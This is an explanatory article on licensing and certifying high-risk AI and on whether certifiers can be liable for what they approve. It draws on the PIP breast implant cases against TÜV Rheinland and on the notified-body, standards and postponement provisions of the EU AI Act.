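# Licensing and certifying high-risk AI, and whether certifiers can be liable for what they approve

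## What licences and certificates are, and how a certifier can be made to pay

A licence is a permission that the law requires before someone may build, sell or operate something. Certification is a statement, by a body other than the maker, that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. Both have long been used to control dangerous things such as aircraft and medical devices, and many proposals would apply them to high-risk AI, meaning AI whose failure could cause serious harm. These proposals place someone between the company that builds a system and the public, such as a government agency that issues licences, a private certifier, or a licensed operator who supervises the system while it runs. Here, "certifier" means any outside body that approves, verifies or audits. Legal terms for such bodies include "notified body" in the EU and "independent verification organization"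 in some American laws and bills.

When an approved system injures someone, that person may seek compensation from the certifier. Even if the approval was wrong, whether the certifier owes anything depends heavily on the industry, the country and often the wording of a contract the injured person has never seen.

### One AI system and the bodies around it

Suppose a company develops a program that reads chest scans and tells hospital doctors which patients may have lung cancer. Before anyone can judge the program, someone has to define "good enough". A standards body, usually a private non-profit organisation, does this by publishing technical requirements. Its standard might require a program to catch 95 of every 100 tumours above a certain size, on scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data.

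Such a standard binds nobody by itself. Verbruggen (2019), in *Tort liability for standards development in the United States and European Union*, distinguishes voluntary standards from technical regulations, which public authorities adopt and the law makes compulsory. The distinction is less clear in practice, because buyers write voluntary standards into their contracts and legislatures refer to them in statutes.

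The company can test its own program and announce that it meets the standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary of the two main international standards organisations, calls this a declaration. The testing still counts as the company's own if an outside consultant does it under the company's control. Certification needs a third party, someone independent of the company who also has no interest in the program as a user. (A hospital that runs its own checks before buying is the second party.)

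The company hires a certifier to carry out an audit, in which the certifier gathers information and evaluates it objectively to find out how far the program meets requirements fixed in advance. The certificate is a separate statement that the certifier may or may not issue after the audit. The certifier can also suspend or withdraw a certificate later, which matters for software that changes every few weeks. In AI policy, "audit" often means something more demanding. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word for rigorous outside checks on the most advanced developers, with deep access to non-public information, and they want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models.

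Certifiers need to be checked too. Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier is competent and independent enough to do a particular kind of assessment. The accreditor examines the certifier's staff and methods, but not the scan reader.

A licence comes from a government regulator. If the law requires one for diagnostic software, selling the software without it is illegal. Selling without a certificate from a private firm is legal but difficult, unless the law makes the certificate a condition of sale. The firm's refusal then keeps the product off the market, just as a regulator's would.

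A hospital buys the program. It misses one patient's tumour, and by the time a doctor finds the cancer, it has spread. The patient has probably never heard of the certifier, and the certificate alone gives her no rights. ISO/IEC states that the assurance it conveys "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". People tend to assume otherwise. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public takes a clean audit to mean that there is no fraud, while auditors see their task as much narrower.

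### What a certifier can lose

The mildest penalty for a wrong approval is a damaged reputation. It works only if the customers who choose the certifier care whether its certificates are true. Hospitals probably care, but the developer usually chooses and pays the certifier. *Tort Liability of Private Safety Auditors in Global Value Chains* (Verbruggen, 2022) summarises research on factory and supplier audits which suggests that auditors are laxer when they assess clients who pay them, when they can sell those clients other services and when they compete on price.

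A certifier can also be penalised in ways that don't compensate the patient. It can lose its accreditation or licence, and with it the right to do business, or an overseer can fine it. Brundage and colleagues propose such an overseer for AI auditors, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. It could inspect audits, impose fines and revoke credentials.

A certifier can be made to pay damages. The developer has the simplest claim because it has a contract with the certifier. If a sloppy audit leads to a recall, the developer can sue the certifier for breaking its promise to do the work properly, within whatever limits the contract sets. But according to Verbruggen, audit contracts also typically require the audited firm to indemnify the auditor, which means the firm must repay what the auditor owes outsiders for harm caused by the firm's own breaches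 of safety rules. Outsiders can still sue the auditor, but the auditor can recover the money only if the firm is able to pay.

Because the patient has no contract, her claim depends on the kind of liability the law imposes. A certifier that is liable for negligence pays only if it failed to take reasonable care in its assessment and that failure caused the harm. If it is liable for outcomes, it pays whenever a system it approved causes harm, however careful the assessment was. Suppose the certifier took reasonable care and tested the scan reader on 10,000 scans, but the patient's type of tumour was so rare that none of them contained it. She would get full damages from the certifier if it were liable for outcomes, but nothing if it were liable only for negligence. As Verbruggen notes, makers of defective products in Europe and the United States already face something close to liability for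 outcomes, though its reach depends on the type of defect and harm. Certifiers mostly face liability for negligence.

Criminal charges are the harshest possibility. They generally require something worse than an honest mistake, such as a knowingly false report or, in some countries, carelessness grave enough to cost lives. Whatever the type of proceeding, the people who sign certificates can have to answer for them in person, even years later. *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento, 2026) reports that engineers who attested to the stability of the Brumadinho dam in Brazil, which collapsed in 2019, are to give evidence in Munich about the role of the German certification group TÜV SÜD.

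### Why an injured stranger has the hardest claim

The patient might first argue that the contract between developer and certifier was made partly for her benefit. German courts rejected that argument from a woman with faulty breast implants. Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* explains that the courts thought accepting it would extend the certifier's liability indefinitely.

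That leaves negligence, for which she must show that the certifier owed her a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm her), that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her injury. English law is a useful guide because courts in other common-law countries, including India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, borrow from it. Verbruggen sets out the English test for whether a duty exists in a new situation. The certifier must have been able to foresee that carelessness would hurt someone like her, the relationship between them must be close enough ("proximity"), and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty.

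Foreseeability is easy to show here, since anyone can see the harm a bad cancer detector could do. Claims fail on proximity, which in the English cases depends more on how much control the certifier had over the danger than on whether the victim knew of the certifier.

*Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), reported in Lloyd's Law Reports, concerned a passenger injured in the crash of an aircraft that a man had built from a kit with an unsuitable gearbox. One defendant had inspected the aircraft and certified it as airworthy, and another had issued its certificate of fitness for flight. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty. The aircraft could not lawfully have taken off without the inspection, and a passenger may assume that those who carried it out took proper care.

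*Sutradhar* had the opposite outcome. A British research council had studied well water in Bangladesh on its own initiative and had not tested for arsenic. The Bangladeshi government relied on the report, and people drank poisoned water. The House of Lords held that the council owed no duty of care, because it did not control the water supply and the claimants might have included the country's whole population.

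The scan reader's certifier looks much like the aircraft inspector if the law forbids sale without its certificate, and like the research council if it published an unsolicited evaluation that a hospital happened to read. Even a compulsory certificate might not be enough to make the certifier liable. In *Marc Rich* the House of Lords refused to make a ship surveyor liable to the owners of lost cargo, partly because the shipowner bore the main responsibility for the vessel, and a court could view an AI developer the same way. The patient's best reply is that *Marc Rich* concerned property. English courts have not let it defeat claims for personal injury.

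The terms of the audit contract can also defeat a patient's claim. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed on garment workers in 2013, survivors and relatives sued Bureau Veritas, an auditing firm that a Canadian retailer had hired to inspect a supplier in the building. The Canadian courts dismissed the case mainly because it was filed too late, but they also found that the firm owed the workers no duty. The retailer's standards covered workplace health and safety but not the building's structure, and the contract had ended some months before the collapse. Bureau Veritas did accept that it would have owed workers a duty for careless work on anything within the scope of its audit. By the same reasoning, a certificate for the accuracy of version 3 of a program may give the patient no claim if version 4 missed her tumour, or if someone tampered with the scans and the audit did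 not cover security.

A patient who proves that the certifier owed her a duty must then prove breach. Courts ask what care is ordinary in the profession, and they often look to the profession's own protocols, as Verbruggen explains. AI auditing has few settled protocols, so it is hard to show that a certifier's care fell short. To prove causation, she must also show that a careful audit would probably have exposed the fault, that the certifier would then probably have refused the certificate or demanded a repair, and that an earlier diagnosis would probably have changed what happened to her.

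Few cases against certifiers reach a verdict. Contaminated cantaloupes from a Colorado farm killed 33 people after the auditing firm PrimusLabs had given the farm a food safety certificate. Several state courts accepted that the auditor owed the victims a duty, but PrimusLabs settled before any trial decided whether it had been careless.

The discussion so far concerns bodily injury. A stranger who has only lost money usually finds it harder to recover from the certifier, because a single false certificate can cost an unlimited number of people money. Ferrari's *The Liability of Private Certification Bodies for Pure Economic Loss* examines this problem of "indeterminate liability" in English and Italian law. Countries treat such claims differently. *Auditors liability towards third parties within the EU* contrasts Belgium, where a financial auditor is liable to any interested third party,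 with Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where the third party must first establish a special duty of care.

### Shielding the developer is a separate question

Whether a certificate protects the developer in a lawsuit is a separate question from whether the certifier is itself liable, though debates about certification often confuse the two. A legislature can answer them in any combination, as shown here with the patient's case.

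| | Certifier can be liable | Certifier cannot be liable |
|---|---|---|
| **Certificate does not protect the developer** | The patient sues both, and the court divides the damages between them. | The patient sues the developer, and recovers nothing if it has gone bankrupt. |
| **Certificate protects the developer** | The patient loses against the developer and must prove that the certifier was careless. | The patient bears the whole loss herself. |

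Protection from liability also varies in strength. A safe harbour shields a party from some or all liability if it meets set conditions. A rebuttable presumption is weaker. For example, the court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the patient proves otherwise.

The two answers affect each other. Verbruggen observes that when a maker can avoid liability by showing that it followed mandatory rules, claimants have a reason to sue the standards body behind those rules. The same reasoning applies to a certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn against the bottom right-hand corner of the table, where neither developer nor auditor is liable for harms within the scope of the audit. They are also wary of shielding developers from liability at all. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses the system in a way that best practice could not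 plausibly have prevented, and that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

### How much a certifier should have at stake

A certifier that faces no liability may approve systems it should reject, because developers pay its fees and may go elsewhere if it is strict. Liability gives it a reason to be strict and to train and supervise the subcontractors who often do the inspecting. Verbruggen argues for a duty of care on these grounds, but concedes that lawsuits against auditors are too rare to change behaviour much by themselves, and that there is no empirical evidence that conflicts of interest cause auditing to fail systematically rather than in particular scandals.

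However, a certifier liable for every loss may refuse to certify, because its fee is fixed while the potential harm grows with the number of people who use the system. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors, who usually have far less capital than developers, may rationally turn down the riskiest systems, where an independent check is most useful. They therefore favour a narrow safe harbour for auditors who follow best practice. Their example, though, is an auditor who fears being sued by the audited company after honest findings have hurt its products or share price. A law could bar that lawsuit and still let injured patients sue the auditor. It probably should, since fear of being sued by the company encourages auditors to be lenient, while fear of being sued by patients encourages them to be careful.

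Nobody has good evidence on how often liability drives certifiers away. English courts have been unimpressed by the argument that it does, reasoning that auditors can buy insurance and pass the cost on in their fees. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, and a certifier without cover may be too poor to pay the damages a court awards.

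## Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

Elisabeth Schmitt, the German woman whose contract argument failed, is one of more than 20,000 people who have sued the certification group TÜV Rheinland over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The group's auditors approved PIP's quality system for years while PIP filled many of its implants with unapproved industrial silicone. German and French courts considered the same audits under the same EU directive, but no patient has won damages in Germany, while several French courts have ordered TÜV to pay.

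### What the auditors checked and what PIP hid

To sell breast implants in the EU, a company needed the CE mark, which required approval from a notified body designated by a member state. The EU AI Act also uses notified bodies. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland's German product-testing company. According to a 2023 ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*), TÜV approved PIP's quality system (its procedures for designing, making and checking its product) on 22 October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In 2004, after breast implants had moved into the EU's highest risk class, TÜV also examined PIP's design file and certified the design. The file named a silicone gel from an American supplier, NuSil.

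Auditors from a sister company, TÜV Rheinland France, carried out the audits or took part in them. TÜV counted thirteen audits, one every 11.5 months on average, though none took place in 2005. PIP always knew in advance when the auditors were coming. The auditors read documents, questioned employees and looked at purchase orders for raw materials, but they took no samples from the production line to analyse.

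From October 2002 PIP used an unapproved gel made with industrial silicone, which was seven times cheaper than the medical grade, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. When employees learned an audit was coming, they hid this gel, and PIP deleted its purchases of it from the purchasing database. The entries for the approved gel, which PIP left unchanged, showed a steep fall in purchases from 2002 and none in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it.

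The implants were rupturing unusually often, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The French health products agency inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained a gel that did not match the design file. TÜV suspended PIP's certificates and later revoked them. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. In 2016 an appeal court convicted its managers, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence.

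Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) puts worldwide sales at around one million implants and the number of women affected at 400,000. Health authorities in France and elsewhere advised women to have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. Evidence of more serious harm is weaker. Medical Xpress' *Breast implant victims win payout from German safety body* (2017) reports that a scientific panel appointed by the European Commission found no link to toxicity in 2014 and saw no need for women to have the implants removed as a precaution.

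### Why the claims fell on the certifier

PIP was the obvious defendant, but it had no money left. Its insurer, Allianz, tried to have the policies annulled, arguing that PIP had deceived it too, but the commercial court in Toulon refused. The policies covered only women treated in France, however, and DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants* reports that the EU's highest court accepted that limit in 2020. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that in one French case, an appeal court held Allianz liable to 29 patients but rejected the claims of two others who had had their operations in Italy and Canada.

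The reinsurer Gen Re thinks so many patients sued TÜV, the notified body, probably in part because PIP lacked adequate insurance cover. For a woman treated outside France, TÜV was often the only company involved that could still pay a large award.

TÜV Rheinland probably could not have paid every victim. In a 2018 interview published in Le Quotidien du Médecin, a lawyer for the victims calculated that €15,000 for each of 400,000 women would come to €6 billion. TÜV Rheinland has reported annual revenue of about €2.3 billion. The claims that courts have allowed add up to a small fraction of the lawyer's figure, partly because most of the women never sued.

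### Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland

Schmitt received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the scandal broke. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that factory visits or a check of PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. In April 2015 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the Medical Devices Directive required of a notified body.

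The court ruled on 16 February 2017. *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the court confirmed that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who end up with the device, not only to help manufacturers reach the market. But the court found no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. The directive let notified bodies choose whether to do these things.

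That freedom ends when there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, and the notified body must then take all the steps necessary to find out. The judges left it to national law to decide when a careless notified body must compensate patients. Under EU law, however, national rules may not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win.

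The court did not decide whether TÜV had overlooked evidence, or whether German or French law would make it liable if it had. Some news reports nevertheless presented the judgment as an acquittal. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017), for instance, reported that TÜV was not responsible for the health risks.

### The German cases

Schmitt lost. The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed her appeal on 22 June 2017, more than four years after her first defeat.

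German law gives a person damages if someone culpably breaks a statute meant to protect people like her. In another patient's case, the Bundesgerichtshof held in its *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* that the rules for notified bodies are such a statute. It set aside a Nuremberg judgment against the patient and ordered a new hearing. From then on, a German patient could claim damages from a certifier without a contract if she could prove that it had broken its duties.

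Nobody managed to prove that. In *PIP breast implants*, a statement of 10 November 2023, TÜV Rheinland announced that the last German claim had failed for good after a judgment in Darmstadt that September. The company counted more than 240 German decisions in its favour, from 20 regional courts and 17 higher regional courts, and said that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts had also rejected claims.

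### The French cases

Under French law, a patient can more easily get a court to consider whether the defendant was at fault. Article 1240 of the civil code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, so she doesn't have to find a statute written for her protection. She can even rely on the breach of a contract she wasn't a party to, if the breach harmed her.

The first French lawsuit nevertheless lasted a decade, with rulings both for and against TÜV. About 1,600 women and half a dozen distributors sought more than €50 million, according to DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013). On 14 November 2013 the Toulon court found TÜV liable and awarded each woman €3,000. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this on 2 July 2015. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that about 1,700 women faced having to repay the €5.8 million they had received in total.

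On 10 October 2018 the Cour de cassation annulled the Aix judgment. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the court applied the Schmitt ruling and reasoned that, because TÜV's side had said it checked PIP's records, the appeal judges should have asked whether those records contained warning signs.

The case then went to Paris, where the appeal court held TÜV liable on 20 May 2021, but only for the period from 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010. That excluded several hundred of the 2,500 women. Others received €3,000 for moral harm, €3,000 for anxiety, or both, as advances on their final compensation. Many of them lived in Venezuela and Colombia. TÜV objected that the CE mark governs only sales in Europe. The Cour de cassation rejected this argument in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), reasoning that users outside the EU also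 trust the mark, and that health authorities in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico had acted after the French agency gave its warning.

A second group of about 20,000 women had sued in Toulon and won advances of €3,000 each on 20 January 2017. According to the appeal court's press release, Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon du 20 janvier* (2021), on 11 February 2021 the court accepted 13,456 claims, worth about €40 million in advances. It rejected the claims of 6,205 women because their papers didn't establish that they had the model TÜV had certified.

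The Cour de cassation ruled on both groups on 25 May 2023. It confirmed that the German company and its French sister had been at fault, and newspapers treated the matter as settled, although questions about compensation remained. The court overturned the awards in the Aix case and sent them to the appeal court in Lyon, because the Aix judges had held TÜV liable for implants from April 2001 onwards while finding that the fraud began at the end of 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. In the Paris case it left the women's awards in place and asked Lyon to decide only whether TÜV's liability to one distributor should start before September 2006.

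Other claims have continued. Implant-Register reports that in January 2024 a French court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them from Britain. The average was over €16,500 each, far above the earlier advances. TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal. In *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) cite two further Cour de cassation rulings, of 31 January and 5 June 2024, which accept that a certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections that could have exposed the defect.

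### "The fraud was undetectable"

TÜV's main defence is that PIP deceived it too. TÜV says PIP gave its auditors complete records for the declared gel and systematically concealed every trace of the undeclared one. Mas's conviction covered this deception. Medical Xpress' *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018) quotes TÜV's conclusion that the fraud "was undetectable".

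In 2013 the Toulon court held TÜV liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The later French judgments are more persuasive, because the courts considered what a careful auditor would have noticed despite the deception. PIP had hidden the gel it was using, but not that it had stopped buying the gel it was supposed to use. Auditors told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had checked the purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009.

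TÜV replied that nobody could have spotted the gap by glancing at the orders. PIP bought seven other NuSil gels and made several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to find the orders for one gel, work out how much of it the year's production needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. The EU court had said that notified bodies have no general duty to examine business records. TÜV's argument is fair for years in which PIP bought too little of the gel, but much weaker for 2004, when PIP bought none and a call to NuSil would have settled any doubt about stocks.

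A drawback of the French reasoning is that a certifier that examines fewer files will find less evidence that would oblige it to investigate further. TÜV could hardly have avoided the duty this way, since its own auditors regarded the purchasing check as routine. A certifier in a newer field, with no routine checks for comparison, might be able to avoid it.

TÜV also disputed causation, arguing that even an unannounced visit might have found nothing. Both appeal courts disagreed. PIP hid the drums of industrial gel only when it expected auditors, so an unannounced visit would have found them.

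The Paris court found other failings that had little to do with PIP's deception. Auditors recorded serious and repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, then played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. TÜV Rheinland France had done business with PIP since 1997 and had grown steadily closer to it. The subsidiary managed PIP's commercial relations with the German notified body and set the fee.

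German courts reached the opposite view of TÜV's conduct, probably in part because they had less evidence. The French judges could use the findings of criminal investigators, who had reconstructed PIP's gel purchases and questioned the auditors about their methods. A patient suing alone for €40,000 would struggle to gather similar evidence.

### Inspections after PIP

The scandal helped bring about stricter rules, as Gen Re noted in a 2020 newsletter. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017, a notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year. It must also visit without warning at least once every five years and test samples of the product. For the highest-risk devices, it must check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material the manufacturer bought or produced matches the number of finished devices, a requirement that seems aimed at fraud like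 PIP's. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

The regulation also requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the state bears the liability. Manufacturers must have enough financial cover for potential claims over their products. National law still determines whether a patient can recover damages from the notified body.

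## Notified bodies and standards under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, relies on notified bodies, the same kind of private certifier that approved PIP's implants. Before selling a high-risk AI system, its developer (the "provider") must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. For some systems, a notified body must confirm this. But providers assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, so a person injured by one of those systems has no certifier to sue.

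### Who checks which system

A system can be high-risk because of its purpose or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists purposes such as ranking job applicants, marking exams and identifying people by their faces. The product rule covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift, if EU product law already requires an outside assessment of that product. Article 43 determines who checks a system, and the European Commission's *Article 43*, part of its online guide to the Act, sets out the options.

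A company that sells software for ranking job applications checks its own compliance with the Act, without a notified body. It must set up a quality management system, write technical documentation and check both against the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. The same procedure applies to all other Annex III purposes, including education and law enforcement, except biometrics. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to these uses, but it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity.

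An Annex III system needs no conformity assessment, not even a self-assessment, if its provider concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still document that conclusion and register the system.

The Act is stricter about biometric systems, meaning those that identify people remotely, sort them by physical traits or infer their emotions. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied either harmonised standards (European technical standards with a special legal status) or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the systems.

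One such system is RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's expression and the film on the screen changes in response. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt its emotion recognition model and tried to certify it themselves with a questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The first version fell short partly because its data recorded too little about race and age to show whether it worked equally well for everyone. After improvements it passed on reliability and fairness, the two of the questionnaire's six dimensions that they examined. Under the Act this would not be enough. Fraunhofer's questionnaire is not a harmonised standard, so if the rules applied today and no such standards were available, a notified body would have to examine the model. (For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum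 authorities, a public market surveillance authority does the notified body's job.)

The lung cancer program from the earlier example reaches the market differently. EU medical device law already requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software, and that body includes the AI Act's requirements in its medical assessment. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of medical device notified bodies, supported this combined procedure as an efficient way to cope with tight deadlines.

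Relying on product law leaves gaps. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body, point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that if product law requires no outside assessment, the AI in the product is not high-risk under this rule, however much danger it adds. Most custom-made medical devices fall into this gap. They could include custom software that informs life-or-death decisions about a patient.

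They also found that several product procedures involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality system, although the Act's own procedures treat that system as central. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, seems to have fixed this in July 2026 by adding a quality system assessment and periodic audits to the combined procedure. It also confirmed that where product law lets manufacturers avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards, they can still do so if they also follow harmonised standards or Commission specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI. The regulation removed machinery from this arrangement, and the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

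Providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots, have separate duties that involve no notified body. But if a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model and that system needs an outside assessment, the Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for the assessment. The Commission must give the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf but charges the provider directly.

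### What a notified body examines

A provider that needs a notified body under the Act's own procedure can generally choose any body designated for its type of system. It must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body first assesses the provider's quality system and the AI's technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data the provider used to train and test the system. It can demand further evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it.

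A notified body can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking the system and made a reasoned request. If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why. If the training data caused the failure, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

These duties are firmer than those of PIP's auditors, whom EU law did not generally require to test anything. But a notified body has to run its own tests only if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, so a person injured by a certified system would have to persuade a court that a careful assessor would not have been satisfied with them. After certification, the notified body must carry out periodic audits, but Annex VII does not say how often and does not require unannounced visits. Makers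 of medical AI face unannounced visits under the device rules adopted after the PIP scandal, but face recognition companies do not.

*Article 44* of the Act limits certificates to four years for biometric systems and five for AI in regulated products. The notified body can renew a certificate after a reassessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The provider can appeal the decision.

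Most AI systems will change long before their certificates expire. The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to reassess the system or issue a supplement to the certificate. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A system that continues to learn after its release does not need one for expected changes that the provider described during the original assessment.

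### Independence, insurance and penalties

The European Commission's *Article 31* sets the conditions for becoming a notified body. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI, and the body may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It must always have staff who understand the relevant types of AI and data, and enough expertise to evaluate any work it subcontracts.

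The provider pays the notified body and often chooses it, which Jacobs and colleagues note is a common criticism of the Act. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that an auditor may also use an AI tool built on the same underlying model as the system it is auditing, so the two could share blind spots. Article 43 does not prohibit this.

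Article 31 also requires notified bodies to carry "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the member state assumes liability or carries out the assessment itself. It sets no minimum sum, so a body that assesses one hospital program and a body that assesses face recognition for a continent might each call its cover appropriate. The insurance pays victims only if some other law makes the notified body liable to them.

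National law, not the AI Act, decides whether a careless notified body owes an injured person damages, what she must prove and how much she can recover. The PIP rulings show how differently German and French courts can answer these questions. The Omnibus adds uncertainty for notified bodies that act on the Commission's behalf. The EU treaties make the Union liable for damage that its institutions cause, so a victim might try to sue the Union, but the regulation does not settle whether she could.

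Public penalties are clearer. A notified body that breaks its duties under Article 31 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also lose its business, because the national authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation if the authority concludes that it no longer meets the requirements or is failing in its duties, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. *Article 37* lets the Commission step in if the member state does not act. To help the authorities monitor them, notified bodies must report the certificates they issue, refuse, suspend or withdraw, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*.

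### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a standard listed there benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities and notified bodies assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must prove compliance another way. A provider of a biometric system also loses the option of self-assessment if it doesn't follow the standard.

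CEN and CENELEC have missed their original deadline for the standards. Autischer and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the set was incomplete and that work would continue during the year. In July, the European Union still gave the late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

Two of the drafts matter most to certifiers. *prEN 18286* describes a quality management system designed around the Act, and treats quality as compliance with all the duties the Act places on providers. *prEN 18285* covers the assessment itself. According to VDE, a German technical association, it will help notified bodies by setting out the phases of an assessment and the evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. It could also help people who sue notified bodies, because AI assessment has lacked a settled protocol and a body that skipped a step in the standard would have to explain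 why.

A standard can be faulty. Suppose one let developers test scan-reading programs without any examples of rare tumours, and every certified program then missed those tumours. The AI Act does not make CEN or CENELEC liable to the patients, who would have to rely on national law, and European courts have rarely considered such claims. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over building materials in Ireland, the EU's highest court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that it can interpret them. It did not have to decide whether a standards body is liable for a faulty standard.

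American courts have more experience with this question. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a finding that a blood banking association was liable to a patient who had contracted HIV from a transfusion, because it had negligently failed to recommend a test that would have screened out some infected donors. Other American courts have found that standards bodies owed no duty to injured users, often because the bodies could not make anyone follow their standards. That reason would be weaker for a harmonised standard, since companies gain a legal advantage by following it.

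### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

While the European standards are unfinished, companies can already obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and improves its procedures. A certificate shows that an auditor found such a management system in place, but it does not certify any particular AI system. A certified company could still sell a hiring program that discriminates against women. Autischer and colleagues note that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act.

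Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system auditors, and adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors need to know about the technology. It also covers impartiality. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that it does not address auditors' use of the same AI model as their clients, or whether clients could have altered the records they provide.

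Jacobs and colleagues explain that Europe's accreditation bodies prefer a product certification standard, ISO/IEC 17065, for notified bodies that follow Annex VII, because those bodies examine an AI system's technical documentation as well as the company's procedures. A firm accredited only to certify management systems has therefore not shown that it can do a notified body's work.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

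The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons were the late standards and member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act needs.

No reliable public figure exists for how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act, but given those delays, the number is probably small. To ease the shortage, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess medical devices and other regulated products check the AI in them too, if the authorities have verified their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The regulation's preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months from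 July 2026, so it might end before the rules for those products begin. Biometrics has no existing notified bodies to draw on.

Many systems will also not need assessment because they are already on sale. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a scan reader in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model after August without a conformity assessment under the Act, until it significantly changes the design. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

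### Who pays for a defective AI system

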